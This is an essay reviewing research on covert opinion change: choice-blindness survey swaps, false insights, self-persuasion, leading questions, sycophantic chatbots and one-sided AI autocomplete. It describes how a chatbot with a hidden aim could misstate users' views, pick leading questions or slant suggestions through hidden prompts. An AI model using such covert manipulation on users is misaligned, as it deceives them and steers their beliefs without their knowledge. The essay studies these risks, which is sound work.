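In the studies so far, the persuader supplied arguments and people then revised their memory to fit. In choice blindness experiments, the experimenter starts by secretly swapping the record of a person's choice or answer for a different one, supplies no arguments, and waits to see whether the person notices. Choice blindness is the failure to notice the swap.

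Johansson and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2005, using a technique from close-up card magic that Strandberg (2020) describes in *The malleability of political attitudes*. The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. In some trials, each photograph had a copy of the other hidden behind it. In those trials, the experimenter laid both cards face down and slid the hidden copy across the table, covering the original card with his sleeve. The participant picked up the face they had just rejected and had to say why they had chosen it.

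In most of these trials, participants accepted the wrong face and gave reasons for preferring it. The reasons fitted the face in their hand, so participants had probably come up with them after the swap. At the end, before revealing the trick, the researchers asked participants whether they would notice such a swap, and almost all of them said yes.

In their experiments, Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups to show that people's explanations were wrong. Johansson and colleagues' method improves on this because they knew what each person had pointed to a few seconds earlier. Later researchers found the same effect with faces on a computer screen, the taste of jam, the smell of tea, financial decisions and eyewitness testimony.

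Political opinions should be harder to swap than a preference between two strangers' faces, which few people would mind losing track of. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a tablet survey that could alter the answers people had given.

For their first experiment, they recruited 140 people, mostly in their early twenties, at Lund University in Sweden. Each person was left alone with the tablet to read 12 proposals on health care, education and the environment, such as returning control of elementary schools from local councils to the state. Participants marked their agreement on a line from 0 to 100 and rated their confidence in each answer. The experimenter then came back and said the tablet would show four of the answers again. The software had moved two of them across the midpoint,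 to a random spot between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85, so that a supporter of a proposal now appeared to oppose it.

Participants had to read each proposal aloud, say where their mark was, and say whether this meant they agreed. Half of them also had to explain their reasons, while the experimenter avoided joining in. A "change" button stayed on the screen throughout, and the experimenter told anyone who hesitated that they could use it. Everyone then rated the same proposals on paper, mixed with new ones, and did so again about a week later. Until then, nobody told them about the switches.

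The second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people and added questions about politics and a short reasoning test. Participants corrected 48.4% of the 277 switches in the first experiment and 50.4% of the 464 in the second. Around three in ten people corrected neither of their two switched answers, four in ten corrected one, and three in ten corrected both.

### How far opinions moved

Opinions that the software had not altered hardly changed. When participants accepted a switch, their later ratings moved considerably towards the false answer. The table shows the average movement in points on the 100-point line, based on the researchers' combined estimates for both experiments.

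| Response to the switch | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it, stated the position only | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted it and gave reasons | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Corrected it, stated the position only | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected it and gave reasons | 3.9 | 1.7 |

Many of these movements crossed the midpoint. On the day of the switch, 73% of accepted answers in the first experiment and 67% in the second were on the opposite side from the participant's original opinion. A week later, the figures were 41% and 47%. By then, 12% and 17% of the answers the software had not changed had also crossed.

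These comparisons somewhat overstate the effect because, although the software switched answers at random, participants chose which switches to accept. They tended to accept switches to answers they had been less sure about, and such opinions may be more likely to cross the midpoint anyway. A fairer comparison is between all switched answers, accepted or not, and all unswitched ones. By that measure, the average shift was about 12 to 13 points on the same day. After a week, it was 4.6 points in the first experiment and 7.3 in the second.

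The same correction also changes the count of people who changed sides. When the accepted and corrected answers are weighted by how common they were, about 26% of all switched answers in the first experiment had crossed the midpoint after a week, against 12% of unswitched answers. In the second experiment, it was 27% against 17%. At least 54% of these crossings in the first experiment and 38% in the second are then attributable to the switch. That is still a lot for a single false mark shown on a screen for a minute or two a week earlier.

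Strandberg and colleagues think an opinion can shift without anyone arguing against it because people partly learn what they believe by observing what they have said and done, much as they would with somebody else. Someone who accepts that she marked 25 infers that she must be against the proposal. When she rates it again, her memory of her real opinion conflicts with the answer on the tablet, and she settles somewhere between them.

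The size of the shift fits this account. In the first experiment, the average answer was 23 points from the midpoint, and the software moved it to 25 points on the other side, 48 points away. People who gave both pieces of evidence equal weight would move 24 points, and those who accepted a switch moved about 24 points on the same day. The match is rough, since accepted answers probably started closer to the middle, and the researchers call it only tentative support. If this account is right, participants were being reasonable, because a record of one's own answer from a few minutes ago is normally good evidence of what one thinks.

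A second explanation is that people resist other people's opinions but have no reason to resist what they believe is their own. In Scientific American's *How Political Opinions Change*, Philip Pärnamets, one of the experimenters, and the psychologist Jay Van Bavel compare the switch to a disagreement over clothes. If your partner says you should wear the blue trousers instead of the red ones you picked, you will probably defend the red ones. But if your partner quietly lays out the blue pair instead, you may assume you changed your mind, put them on, and decide they look rather good. A persuader who could pass off a position as the user's own would avoid that resistance.

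### Reasons for a position one never took

People who accepted a swapped answer and explained it shifted about 50% further toward it that day than people who only stated it, and almost twice as far after a week. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that the invented reasons helped cause the change. The reasons were clearly confabulated, because these people had originally marked the opposite answer.

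That conclusion is plausible but less secure than it looks. Participants who had to give reasons corrected more of the switches (53.3% against 43.6% in the first experiment, and 55.6% against 45.7% in the second), though the difference could be due to chance. But if some people with firmer opinions noticed the error only when they tried to defend it, those who still accepted a switch after giving reasons would have had weaker opinions to begin with, and might have shifted further for that reason. Across all switches, accepted or not, asking for reasons increased the same-day shift by only 3.0 points in the first experiment and 3.4 in the second, and neither increase is reliably different from zero. Giving reasons may have helped some people notice the switch and made the others hold the swapped opinion more firmly.

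The evidence from how long people talked is also inconclusive. In the second experiment, people spent between 36 and 255 seconds on each explanation. Longer explanations went with larger shifts when people had corrected the switch, but not when they had accepted it. Based on informal observation, the researchers think that some people began to argue for the false position before correcting it, and that the arguments they had already made still influenced them. If so, correcting a false statement of one's opinion does not fully undo its effect once one has started to defend it.

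An outsider who heard the explanations would have had trouble picking out the false ones. Strandberg and colleagues note that earlier comparisons of explanations for real and swapped choices found no differences in meaning or emotional tone. The people who gave the explanations appeared sincere. A fluent, personal explanation of a view is therefore weak evidence that the person reached it unaided.

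Calling an argument somebody else's has the opposite effect. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche and colleagues (2016) gave people short logic problems and asked them to choose an answer and argue for it. Participants then saw the problems again, each with another participant's answer and argument, and decided whether to change their minds. For one problem, the researchers had swapped the labels, so that the participant's own answer and argument appeared as the other person's, and a different answer appeared as the participant's.

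Among people who did not notice the trick, 56% in one experiment and 58% in the other rejected the argument that they had written themselves a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if it supported a wrong answer than a right one, so they weren't just dismissing anything they thought a stranger had written. They examined the argument more carefully than they had when they wrote it, which often improved their judgment.

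The design leaves some doubt about why participants rejected their old arguments. They believed that they had given a different answer, so they may have been trying partly to stay consistent with it. That would not by itself explain why bad arguments fared worse than good ones, however. If people really do go easier on arguments they take to be their own, then those who improve someone else's idea and come to remember it as theirs may criticize it less, as well as taking undue credit for it. The woman who did the sum about buses might find the weak point in her case more easily if she read it under someone else's name, although nobody has shown this for political arguments that a chatbot supplied.

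### Who notices

In the second experiment of Strandberg and colleagues, politically engaged people did not catch more switches than others, which suggests that people don't accept switches mainly because they care too little about politics. Participants were more likely to correct a switch if their original opinion was strong, if they were confident in it, and if they scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People on the political left also corrected more switches, but the researchers suspect that this was because more of the left-wing participants were strongly committed to their side.

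Strandberg, Hall and colleagues looked for other predictors in a smaller study, *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2019). The 118 participants answered a political survey and then explained some of their answers, three of which the researchers had switched to the opposite side. Participants corrected 58.4% of the switches. The researchers had measured how extreme each opinion was, how central it was to the person, and how committed the person was to it. A week earlier, they had also measured each person's political awareness, preference for consistency, and need for cognition, which is roughly how much someone enjoys hard thinking.

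Only extremity predicted correction. The researchers take this as evidence against the explanations that people accept a switch to avoid the discomfort of inconsistency or because they can't be bothered to think. The null results are limited evidence, because a study of 118 people can easily miss a modest effect. They also don't contradict the earlier finding on reasoning puzzles, since someone can enjoy thinking without being good at catching a tempting error.

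This means that being interested in politics or enjoying argument does not reliably protect people from defending a swapped opinion. People are best protected on questions where they already hold extreme views, but users who turn to a chatbot to make up their minds rarely hold such views.

### Politeness, weak opinions and inattention

These results could also arise if participants noticed the false answer but said nothing, out of politeness or to avoid looking confused in front of a researcher. Strandberg and colleagues reply that their method avoids the problem of participants trying to please, because participants believed the false answer was their own. But this holds only for those who did believe it. Someone who noticed the switch and argued for the false position anyway could have stuck to it in the later surveys to stay consistent. The researchers accept that giving reasons aloud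 may work partly as a public commitment.

Politeness is unlikely to explain every case in which participants accepted a swapped answer. Participants could correct an answer by pressing one button, the experimenter invited corrections at any sign of hesitation, and they corrected half of the switches. The shifts in opinion also persisted a week later, in a paper survey that showed no false answers. A cleaner test would have participants review their answers alone and take the final survey from someone with no apparent link to the experimenter.

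A better objection is that participants held these opinions weakly, and it is partly correct. Their average confidence was 56 or 58 out of 100 in the answers whose switches they accepted, and 70 or 77 in those they corrected. But they reproduced the answers that hadn't been switched to within a point or two on average, even after a week, so they had opinions and weren't answering at random. Their initial confidence also didn't predict how far their opinions later moved. It seems that an opinion can be quite stable when left alone and still change when someone misreports it to the person who holds it.

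Simple inattention can't explain much, because participants had to read out the proposal and describe the mark before they could accept it. They may have noticed something odd and explained it away as a slip of the finger or a misreading of the question. If so, they failed to suspect the tablet, which would still count as covert influence in the sense used here. Even people who caught one switch often kept trusting the tablet, since four in ten participants corrected one switch and accepted the other.

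About 70% of participants caught at least one of two switches. Reversing people's opinions outright is therefore a risky way to persuade them in secret, because many will notice, and a company that tried it on a million users would soon get complaints. The participants were mostly young Swedes at a university, so the rates may differ elsewhere. *Thinking About Thinking* (2026), a review of 108 studies, found that people are rarely completely unaware of how they reach decisions, though their understanding can be inaccurate or incomplete. The switch results should not be taken to mean that people have no insight into their own thinking.

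### When a chatbot tells users what they think

A chatbot can misreport a user's opinion whenever it sums up a conversation ("so cost is your main concern, and you're leaning towards buses"), drafts a letter on her behalf, or draws on stored notes about her views from earlier chats. If she misses the error and goes on to explain or develop the misreported view, she is in much the same position as a participant defending a switched answer. An accidental misreport could steer her just as a deliberate one would.

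The closest evidence comes from a Swedish election. In *How the polls can be both spot on and dead wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) surveyed people on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, secretly altered their answers, and asked them to explain some of the altered ones. They then added up the answers and showed participants which coalition the total favoured. Participants noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the false total. This shows that people can accept a false summary of their overall politics when it is based on altered answers they have already failed to notice. It does not prove that summaries are especially hard to check, because the total was consistent with the altered answers.

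Strandberg lists a 2007 experiment by other researchers in which participants still missed swaps when a computer-generated character presented the faces. That character did not converse as a modern chatbot does, and the choices were again about faces.

The effect could be weaker or stronger in a chat. Users can often scroll up to see what they wrote, which participants could not do, and they may know that chatbots make mistakes. But a summary can misstate an opinion only slightly, turning "I wonder about the cost" into "you're worried about the cost", which is harder to catch because it is nearly right. If people settle halfway between their own view and the reported one, a summary that overstates their view by 10 points would move it by about 5, and a series of small overstatements could add up. This is an extrapolation, since the survey moved every answer across the midpoint and did not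 test small changes.

None of these experiments had a language model summarise a person's views. To test this directly, researchers would record people's opinions privately, let them discuss the subject with a chatbot, and randomly give them either an accurate or a slightly slanted summary of their views. Some participants would only confirm the summary, and others would explain it. The researchers would count the corrections, measure everyone's opinions again a week later, and ask what each person had thought at the start. The main comparison should include everyone, even those who corrected the summary, because excluding them would give the result the same weakness as the figures for accepted switches. The test could also measure how many people had changed their minds without knowing it. Strandberg and colleagues did not ask about this, and Wolfe and Williams studied it only with written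 texts.

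## When the feeling of discovery is produced from outside

In most chats, nobody swaps a user's answers or misreports their views. The chatbot asks the woman how many buses the tram money would buy, she does the sum, and suddenly it seems obvious to her that buses are the better choice. Psychologists call this an insight, or aha moment. The answer comes all at once, with surprise, pleasure and a strong sense that it is right. She may take the feeling as a sign that her conclusion is true and that it is her own. Research gives her some reason to think the feeling indicates truth, but very little to think it shows the conclusion is her own.

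### Why sudden answers deserve some trust

People's sudden answers are right more often than the answers they work out step by step. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* compared the two in more than 400 people, who tried three kinds of word puzzle and reported how they found each answer. In one kind, compound remote associates, solvers look for a word that goes with all the words they are given, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake".

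| Puzzle | Sudden answers that were correct | Worked-out answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Compound remote associates | 63% | 38% |
| TriBond | 38% | 19% |
| LocBond | 63% | 34% |

According to the review *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight*, the same advantage appears with anagrams, picture puzzles and magic tricks. Accuracy also rises with the strength of the feeling. In one experiment, participants squeezed a grip sensor as soon as they felt an insight coming, before they had time to check it. The harder they squeezed, the more likely they were to be right.

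Part of this advantage may come from the way people fail. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* repeats earlier researchers' proposal that an insight arrives whole or not at all, whereas someone reasoning under time pressure can submit a half-finished guess. A wrong guess is then counted as an error in reasoning, but an insight that never comes leaves a blank, which isn't counted as an error for either method. Even if sudden answers are right more often than reasoned ones, they may not usually be right. In TriBond, most of them were wrong.

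Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) argue in *The Eureka Heuristic* that the feeling of insight signals that a new idea fits what a person already knows, much as a chess master's hunch draws on years of games. People need such a signal because they do much of their problem solving outside awareness and can't inspect the steps. The feeling can therefore be no more reliable than the knowledge behind it. A chatbot that has spent twenty minutes telling someone about construction overruns has supplied much of that knowledge, so it influences which ideas will seem to fit.

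The theory also gives no reason to think that the feeling indicates whose idea it was. Most of the people whom Maier helped with his swinging cord did not realize that the idea had come from him. *Where Does Eureka Come From?* tested this more directly by giving participants hints that they could not afterwards report. A true hint multiplied by 1.87 the odds that a correct solution would feel like an insight. If half of the correct solutions felt like insights without a hint, about 65% would with one.

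### A solved anagram makes a claim seem truer

If people use the feeling of insight to judge ideas, then a feeling produced by one thing should affect how they judge another. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested this with 300 people and 26 factual statements, half of them false. Each statement contained a scrambled word, which participants had 20 seconds to solve. They rated statements, including false ones, as truer when they had solved the anagram. The difference was especially large, at 0.63 standard deviations, when they also reported an aha moment.

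The follow-up, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), used 15 claims that nobody can prove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". Participants had 15 seconds to unscramble the last word of each claim ("oinliusl" in this example). They then saw the full sentence, rated it from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), and said whether they had felt an aha moment. A control group only rated the full sentences. The researchers ran the experiment on 1,500 Americans and repeated it on another 1,500. The table gives average ratings, with the effect in standard deviations in brackets.

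| Comparison | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram group against control group | 6.62 and 5.75 (0.46) | 6.81 and 6.22 (0.29) |
| Aha moment against none | 7.21 and 6.35 (0.23) | 7.34 and 6.52 (0.25) |
| The same, solved anagrams only | 7.28 and 6.29 (0.23) | 7.29 and 6.45 (0.23) |

The effects are small but replicate well. The last row is evidence against the simpler explanation that solving a claim's anagram just makes the claim easier to process. Aha moments still made a difference among solved anagrams, which they should not have done if solving alone were enough.

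The comparisons have two weaknesses, though. First, the researchers dropped anyone who had solved none or all of the anagrams, or had felt an aha moment on none or all of them. Those rules could remove people only from the anagram group, and they removed about a third of it, so chance no longer fully decided who was in which group. Second, the researchers could not assign aha moments, so these might depend on what a participant already believed. Someone who already thinks free will is an illusion might find the missing word faster, feel a stronger aha and give a higher rating because of that opinion. The researchers found that the claims people rated truest overall produced no more aha moments than the rest, but that doesn't rule out a link between one person's opinion and her own aha moments.

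A second experiment dealt with some of this by giving everyone anagrams and varying when they solved them. Of the 1,564 people who started, 676 remained in the analysis. Participants who solved the anagram inside the claim and rated the claim straight away gave an average rating of 6.94. Those who solved the anagram and waited ten seconds before seeing the claim gave an average of 5.98, half a standard deviation lower. Two groups who solved their anagrams after rating the claims gave about the same ratings as this delayed group (5.97 and 5.90). Aha moments raised ratings by almost a point in the immediate group but made no reliable difference in the delayed one.

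Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that the insight and the claim must come at the same time. But the delayed group differed in more than the ten-second delay, because its participants solved the word by itself, with a hint, before seeing the sentence it belonged to. Perhaps the insight has to come from finding the missing piece of the claim itself, and an insight about something else would have little effect even at the right moment. A persuader could use that more easily than an unrelated anagram, by setting out an argument and leaving the last step to the listener. Matthew Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, wonders whether advertisers already do this with the riddles on buses and Tube trains that take a moment to "get".

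Participants rated each claim once, within seconds, so nobody knows whether it still seemed truer the next day.

### Producing a false insight

In those experiments the insight was usually correct ("oinliusl" does spell "illusion"), but it made people more certain of a claim it did not support. A persuader might prefer people to have the insight about the wrong answer itself. A false insight is a sudden feeling of discovery attached to a wrong or unsupported idea, and until recently psychologists had to wait for false insights to occur on their own.

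In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) induced false insights in psychology students. They had 150 students memorise ten related words, such as "plants", "soil", "compost" and "seedling", and then solve four anagrams, one of which was a lure. To someone who has just memorised gardening words, the letters RGNDENEA look like a scrambled "gardener", but they spell "endanger". Students had false insights on 37% of the lures and on 7 to 9% of the other anagrams.

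In a second experiment, with 150 people online, the researchers separated the effect of the word list from the effect of the lure's resemblance to the expected word. Lures that resembled the expected word produced false insights 24% of the time after a related list and 7% of the time after a random one. By the subtraction used earlier for control groups, the related list accounted for at least 71% of the false insights in the primed group. When the lures lacked that resemblance, the related list made no reliable difference (12% against 9%). The effect required both a context that brought an idea to mind and a puzzle that the idea nearly fitted.

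The students' false insights felt only slightly weaker than their true ones, at 5.8 against 6.1 on a ten-point scale in the first experiment and 5.4 against 6.1 in the second. That difference is far too small for anyone to sort their own insights by. In *The illusion of insight* (Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues, 2023), a simple warning had no effect on 255 participants' false insights, and a detailed explanation of how the trick worked reduced them a little.

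Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen use the term "insight fallacy" for concluding that an idea must be true solely because it came with a feeling of insight. Their example is the mathematician John Nash, who developed schizophrenia. Asked why he believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world, he replied that his ideas about supernatural beings had come to him in the same way as his mathematical ones, so he took them seriously. An insight can be a fair reason to think an idea is probably true, but the fallacy is to treat it as settled. People may also find it hard to give up the idea, since in one study those who had just had an insight were less willing to accept a different solution.

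But whether an insight is probably true depends on who set the problem. People have learned to trust their insights on problems that nobody had rigged, whereas the lures were rigged to produce false ones. In one of the two sets of lures, students found the right answer 4% of the time and had a false insight 39% of the time, so about nine in ten aha moments would have been wrong even if every right answer had come with one. In the other set, with 27% right answers and 35% false insights, more than half would have been wrong. A chatbot with a hidden aim chooses both the context and the question, just as Grimmer and colleagues controlled both. It is unknown whether this effect carries over from anagrams to arguments, and most political questions have no answer key to check an insight against.

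### Persuading oneself

People can be more easily persuaded by arguments they produce than by arguments they hear, an effect psychologists call self-persuasion. In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King had students take turns giving a short talk in favour of an assigned position while the others listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers' opinions moved further towards the position than the listeners' did. People listening to a speech know that someone is trying to persuade them. Elliot Aronson, reviewing decades of this research in 1999, argued that self-persuasion has strong and lasting effects because people believe that the motive for change came from within.

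Participants in the Swedish tablet surveys who confabulated reasons for a swapped answer did something similar, except that they thought they already held the position.

Self-persuasion is not always more effective, however. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that its advantage shrinks as the arguments get harder to think of. In the paper's own experiment, 527 Americans argued either for or against their own view on subjects such as postal voting. Most argued with a chatbot that took the other side, and 58 wrote an essay alone. People who defended their own view while the chatbot supplied the opposing arguments shifted further towards the other side than people who argued against their own view, by 0.20 standard deviations. The researchers had expected the opposite. Among people arguing against their own view, those who used the chatbot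 shifted no more than those who wrote an essay alone.

So a chatbot that argues well may persuade users more than one that has them make the arguments themselves. Self-persuasion might help conceal the influence, but Zhu and colleagues did not study this. Their participants knew they had been told which side to take, and nobody asked them afterwards whose arguments had persuaded them.

### Questions that help and questions that lead

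An easy way to get people to produce an argument is to ask them for it, and this can benefit them. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements were logical. Some had no help, some read an AI's explanation of why a statement was or wasn't logical, and some got the same information from the AI as a question. For example, if a statement claimed that trams are unreliable because a neighbour's tram was late, the AI might explain that one late tram proves little, or it might ask, "If one tram was late, does it follow that most are?"

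MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that people who got questions from an AI system were better at spotting flawed statements than people who got explanations or nothing. The questions also made them want more information before they made up their minds, whereas an insight makes people want less.

The AI in this experiment was always right about the logic, so its questions always pointed at something worth noticing. The method would work just as smoothly if they pointed at something less worth noticing. "How many buses would the same money buy?" is a fair question, and so is "How many passengers would still drive if there were only buses?" A chatbot that asks only the first is arguing for buses without saying so. In both the experiment and the tram chat, the user does the reasoning and may do it well. But a flaw in the statement determined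 what the AI asked in Danry and colleagues' experiment, whereas the company's instruction determines it in the tram chat. To notice this, the woman would need to know which questions the chatbot had passed over.

She might also be worse at remembering the source of an answer she had worked out than of one she had read. The experiments on improving other people's ideas suggest this, because the mental work led people to claim an idea as their own. Nobody seems to have tested this, and there appears to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI persuaded people mainly by asking questions and the researchers then measured whether people felt the conclusion was their own. Research on writers' sense of control comes closer to measuring that feeling, but the AI in those studies suggests wording instead of asking questions.

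Several recent studies partly address this problem. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that language models weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories merely by getting them to reflect on how uncertain those beliefs were. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated with a language model, and the researchers examined what it had said to those who changed their minds. Its probing questions shifted their stance 45% of the time, and its logical arguments 50%. Only 31% of users rated the questions as persuasive, and 34% the arguments. Both may work better than people realise, but leaving out everyone who did not change their mind inflates the success rates.

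*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) did ask participants how far they agreed that their decision reflected their own judgment rather than the agent's influence, though the AI's persuasion in that study did not rely on questions. The wording treats judgment and influence as alternatives, but both were present in the tram case, where the woman used her own judgment on material that the chatbot had picked.

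### Flattery and the feeling of being persuaded

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) looked for several techniques, including leading questions, in spoken conversations between a chatbot and people in Britain. The only topic for the 616 participants was whether feminism has gone too far (10 on the scale) or not far enough (0). Three groups each talked with a chatbot for about ten minutes. One group's chatbot was instructed to hold that feminism had not gone far enough, another's to hold that it had gone too far, and the third's was given no stance. None of the chatbots was instructed to persuade. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a chatbot. Participants learned about the instructions only afterwards.

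All three chatbots moved opinions, including the one without a stance. The right-hand column below subtracts its effect from the others.

| Chatbot's stance | Shift compared with no chatbot | Shift compared with the chatbot without a stance |
|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | −0.59 |
| None | −0.37 | 0 |
| Too far | +0.38 | +0.75 |

Frantzi and colleagues describe the "not far enough" chatbot as the stronger persuader, based on a comparison with no chatbot. But the other instruction made the bigger difference when the comparison was with an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot given that instruction also asked more leading questions and more often hedged or changed the subject, so the experiment can't show whether the questions helped it persuade or only made up for missing arguments.

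The researchers also used a second AI model to check the transcripts for sycophancy, defined as flattering the user or softening the conversation so much that the user's position went largely unchallenged. This check flagged 98% of conversations with the chatbot that had no stance and 87% of the others. Users whose chatbot was sycophantic felt more in agreement with it, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive, but their opinions moved no further than other users' opinions did.

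The null result does not rule out an effect of about half a point in either direction, which is more than the chatbot without a stance achieved. Nearly every conversation contained some flattery, so only around 40 of the 452 were available for comparison. The researchers also observed the flattery rather than assigning it, so the result could partly reflect the kind of user who draws flattery out of a chatbot. The same is true of the effect on how conversations felt, though that effect was much clearer.

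Users rated the three chatbots about equally persuasive, although their opinions had moved by different amounts and in different directions. If the researchers had used those ratings to detect influence, they would have learned more about how agreeable the chatbot was than about how it had changed users' views.

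## Writing assistants that suggest one side of an argument

Someone who reads a chatbot's reply knows that the words are not her own, but with autocomplete this is harder to tell. Suppose the woman with the tram question writes to her city council instead of asking a chatbot. She types "The tram would" and pauses, and the assistant suggests "cost more than a whole fleet of new buses" in grey text after her cursor. She agrees and presses the tab key, and the words become part of her letter. If a company had instructed the assistant to argue against trams, she would have approved every word of the company's argument herself.

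### How to slant an autocomplete

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post on whether social media is good for society. About two-thirds of them wrote with an assistant that suggested one side of the argument. Whenever a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the editor sent the text so far to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and a suggestion appeared letter by letter. Writers could accept it word by word, ask for a different one, or keep typing.

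The researchers slanted the assistant without retraining the model. They added a hidden line before the writer's text that asked the model to explain why social media was good for society or, in the other group, why it was bad. When writers argued strongly for the opposite side, the suggestions still followed them, because a language model continues whatever text it receives. So the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both in place, raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% when the writer had begun the sentence.

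Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. Jakesch and colleagues counted sentences rather than paragraphs, and because they used logistic regression, the doubling probably refers to odds. People without an assistant argued that social media was good in 28% of their sentences, and doubling the odds would raise that to about 44% rather than 56%.

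The effect also carried over into a survey afterwards. Of the people who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone. By the subtraction used earlier, at least 22% of the favourable answers in the first group were due to the assistant. Each assistant moved opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations in its own direction. The effect on the essays was largest among people who took less than 160 seconds, but it was also clear among those who took four to six minutes, so hurried writers accepting whatever appeared can't explain all of this.

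Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought beforehand, because stating a view at the start might have committed people to it. The assistants shifted these recalled opinions too, by 0.14 standard deviations. This looks like a small version of the error that Wolfe and Williams found, in which people remember their old opinion as closer to their new one than it was. The study therefore had no measure of participants' original opinions that was unaffected by the assistants.

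### A list of arguments and an earlier baseline

Williams-Ceci and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, filled that gap in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the paper's two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
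|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Essay topic | Standardised testing in education | Death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Slant | In favour of testing | Liberal or conservative, depending on the topic |
| Comparisons | People who wrote alone, and people who first read a list of the AI's arguments | People who wrote alone, and each person's own opinion weeks earlier |

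The suggestions were about 24 words long. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. After writing the essay, participants rated their opinion on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 meaning "not sure." They also answered questions on unrelated topics, which disguised the purpose of the study.

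In the first experiment, people who used the slanted assistant were, on average, nearly half a point closer to its position afterward than people who wrote alone. An average of half a point could mean that half the people moved one step along the scale, or that one in eight moved all the way from "no" to "yes" and nobody else moved.

Reading the arguments as a list had a weaker effect than meeting them as suggestions, so the information alone does not explain the whole shift. The comparison does not show what made the difference. Timing may have mattered, since people saw the list once, before they started, while the suggestions kept arriving as they decided what to say. It may also have mattered that a suggestion continues the writer's own sentence, which makes it less obviously someone else's case than the list was.

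About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so random assignment doesn't make this group comparable with the people who wrote alone. But the comparison probably understates the shift. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so those who accepted none here probably started further from its position.

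The second experiment gives firmer evidence of change because the researchers had each person's opinion from weeks before the essay. People who used the slanted assistant moved from that baseline towards its side, while people who wrote alone did not.

### What the writers noticed

In the 2023 experiment, participants rated how much they agreed that the assistant's suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" and that the assistant "inspired or changed my thinking and argument". Science News reports that roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and Dolan reports that most rejected the idea that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

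Both statements are awkward to answer. Somebody who found the suggestions sensible but one-sided has no right answer to the first. The second combines being inspired with being changed, and a writer could easily accept one and reject the other. They do at least separate noticing a slant from noticing its effect, and in 2023 the two went in opposite directions:

| Writer's own view, as far as the researchers could tell | Called the suggestions unbalanced | Said the assistant had affected their argument |
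|---|---|---|
| Same side as the assistant | 10% | 34% |
| Opposite side | 30% | about 20% |

People who disagreed with the assistant were three times as likely to notice its slant, but less likely to report that it influenced them. They may in fact have been influenced less, since they also accepted fewer suggestions. Noticing the slant may also have convinced them that they had corrected for it.

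The figures don't support the usual summary of these results, that most people were unaware of being influenced, because they don't show that most people were influenced. In 2023, a net change of ten people in every hundred would produce the gap in favourable answers, and at least twenty in every hundred said the assistant had affected them. Many of those who denied any influence could therefore have been correct. It is still unknown whether people who reported an influence changed their opinions more than people who denied it. Data from the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues could be used to test this, because it recorded an early and a later opinion from each person. The reports of Nisbett and Wilson's students bore no relation to the real effects, which gives some reason to expect little difference.

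Expertise may not help people resist or recognize such influence. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The false prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but the agents largely insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgment.

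### Telling writers about the slant

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. They expected the warning to work because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation, but neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

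How much this shows depends on how the messages were worded. Naaman describes them as saying that the AI would be, or had been, biased. Science News compares them to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which would tell a writer much less about the slant. Even if a writer is clearly told about the bias, to correct for it she has to know how far it has moved her, which people seem least able to observe in themselves. The experiment also split 1,097 people among several conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the messages.

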